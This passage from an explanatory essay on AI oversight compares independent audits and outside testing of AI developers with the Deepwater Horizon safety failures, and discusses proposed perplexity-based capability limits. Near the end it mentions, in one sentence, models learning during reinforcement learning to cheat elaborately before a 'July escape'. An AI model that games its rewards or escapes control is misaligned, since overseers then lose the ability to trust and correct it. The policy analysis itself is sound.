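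### Do outsiders know enough?

People inside a company know its models best, and an outside checker will miss things they would catch. But an outsider who is less reliable on average can still reduce the chance of a disaster, provided their mistakes do not depend on the developer's schedule.

Suppose that one release in ten is rushed, and that each of a developer's four safeguards fails 55% of the time on a rushed release and 5% of the time on any other. These are the numbers from the invented drilling example, so all four fail on about one release in 109. Now replace one safeguard with an outside check that fails 30% of the time, whether or not the developer is in a hurry:

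0.3 × (0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³) = 0.0050

All four safeguards now fail together on about one release in 199. The outside check fails three times as often as the safeguard it replaced, but the risk of total failure still falls by 45% because nearly all total failures happen in rushed releases, when the in-house safeguard is at its worst. The exchange reduces the risk as long as the outside check fails less than about 55% of the time. Keeping the in-house safeguard as well would reduce it further.

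An outside tester has less of this advantage if the developer's schedule also limits the testing, as when the tester gets only two days with a model because the launch is on Friday. Early access and a guaranteed minimum testing time would therefore make testers more independent than a rule about fees alone would.

The experts who later rejected the bladder effect did not need to have worked on the well, because they had hindsight and well-understood physics. Outside testers of AI have neither, so they may need to know much more about how the developer trained the model.

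It is also unclear who would do the Illinois audits. The law firm Latham & Watkins says that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. If only two or three firms qualify, one flawed method could weaken the checks on every large developer.

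An auditor may also defer to its client. The Illinois law bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable firm the following year. The developer can also forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes, which makes it harder for them to defend an unwelcome finding later. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had a similar concern about offshore verification.

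The state could choose the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running the Act, so it could pay auditors from a similar fee. Public money would not be enough by itself. The old offshore regulator was also publicly funded, but it was short of staff and had an interest in more drilling.

### The cost of waiting, and who has the last word

Delay can itself be dangerous. At Macondo, leaving the hole open while waiting for better centralizers would have carried some risk. AI developers can make a similar argument against delaying a release. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in this argument, describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can help people fix security flaws before attackers have equally good tools. If that is right, holding back a model can leave software exposed for longer.

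Outside testing need not cause as much delay as a precaution on a rig, where the crew often has to stop one job before starting another. A government tester could examine early versions of a model while the developer finishes training it. The tester would still have to check the final version, since later training can change how a model behaves, but it could build on its earlier work.

Spreading authority among more people can leave them unsure who has the final say, as BP's reorganisation did. The same could happen at a developer whose advisory group, board committee, auditor and government tester all had some influence over a release, and each might assume that another had looked at a worrying result.

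The confusion is less likely if several people can stop a release but only one named person can restart it, after explaining in writing why the objection no longer applies. Even then, a right to stop work is weak if it depends on someone's sense of danger, as it did for the mudlogger on the Deepwater Horizon. It would help to agree, before each test, which results count as a failure, as American offshore rules now require for negative pressure tests.

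### Shared limits on capability

All these measures leave the competition in place. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two main principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

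If every developer had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind its competitors by stopping. That would weaken the competitive pressure that leads to rushed tests, thin monitoring and postponed repairs alike, whereas outside audits can catch only some of the results.

AI developers in several countries compete for the same customers, and no single government can impose a rule on all of them. Offshore drilling has no close equivalent to this. BP held the lease on Macondo, so no rival could take that oil while BP waited for centralizers, and one national regulator could set the same rule for every operator in the Gulf.

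OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The calculation starts from the probability, p, that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and averages over all N pieces:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this ability to predict text underlies most of what modern AI can do. He also published the company's scores, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors where it stood.

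Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's scores and an offer to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which the score does not cover. In this later stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve problems.

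Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). By this rough estimate, a cap on perplexity would stretch a year's progress to about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34.

Vladimir Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. The result could also overstate the benefit of a cap, because developers who could no longer improve the first stage of training would put more effort into everything else. Slower progress would still give safety teams more time, but more of that progress might come from reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's models learned to cheat more elaborately before the July escape.

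The scores would also be hard to compare, because perplexity depends on the text the model has to predict, and OpenAI used its own private code. Developers would need a common test text, but they could train on it if they saw it in advance, so an outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the measurements itself. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

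Without those details, the limits would be voluntary promises, like the one Anthropic withdrew. A common limit with a reliable checker would be harder to abandon, but it would also make every developer depend on the same measurement. If the score missed a dangerous ability that models gained late in training, every developer could pass the limit without detecting it.
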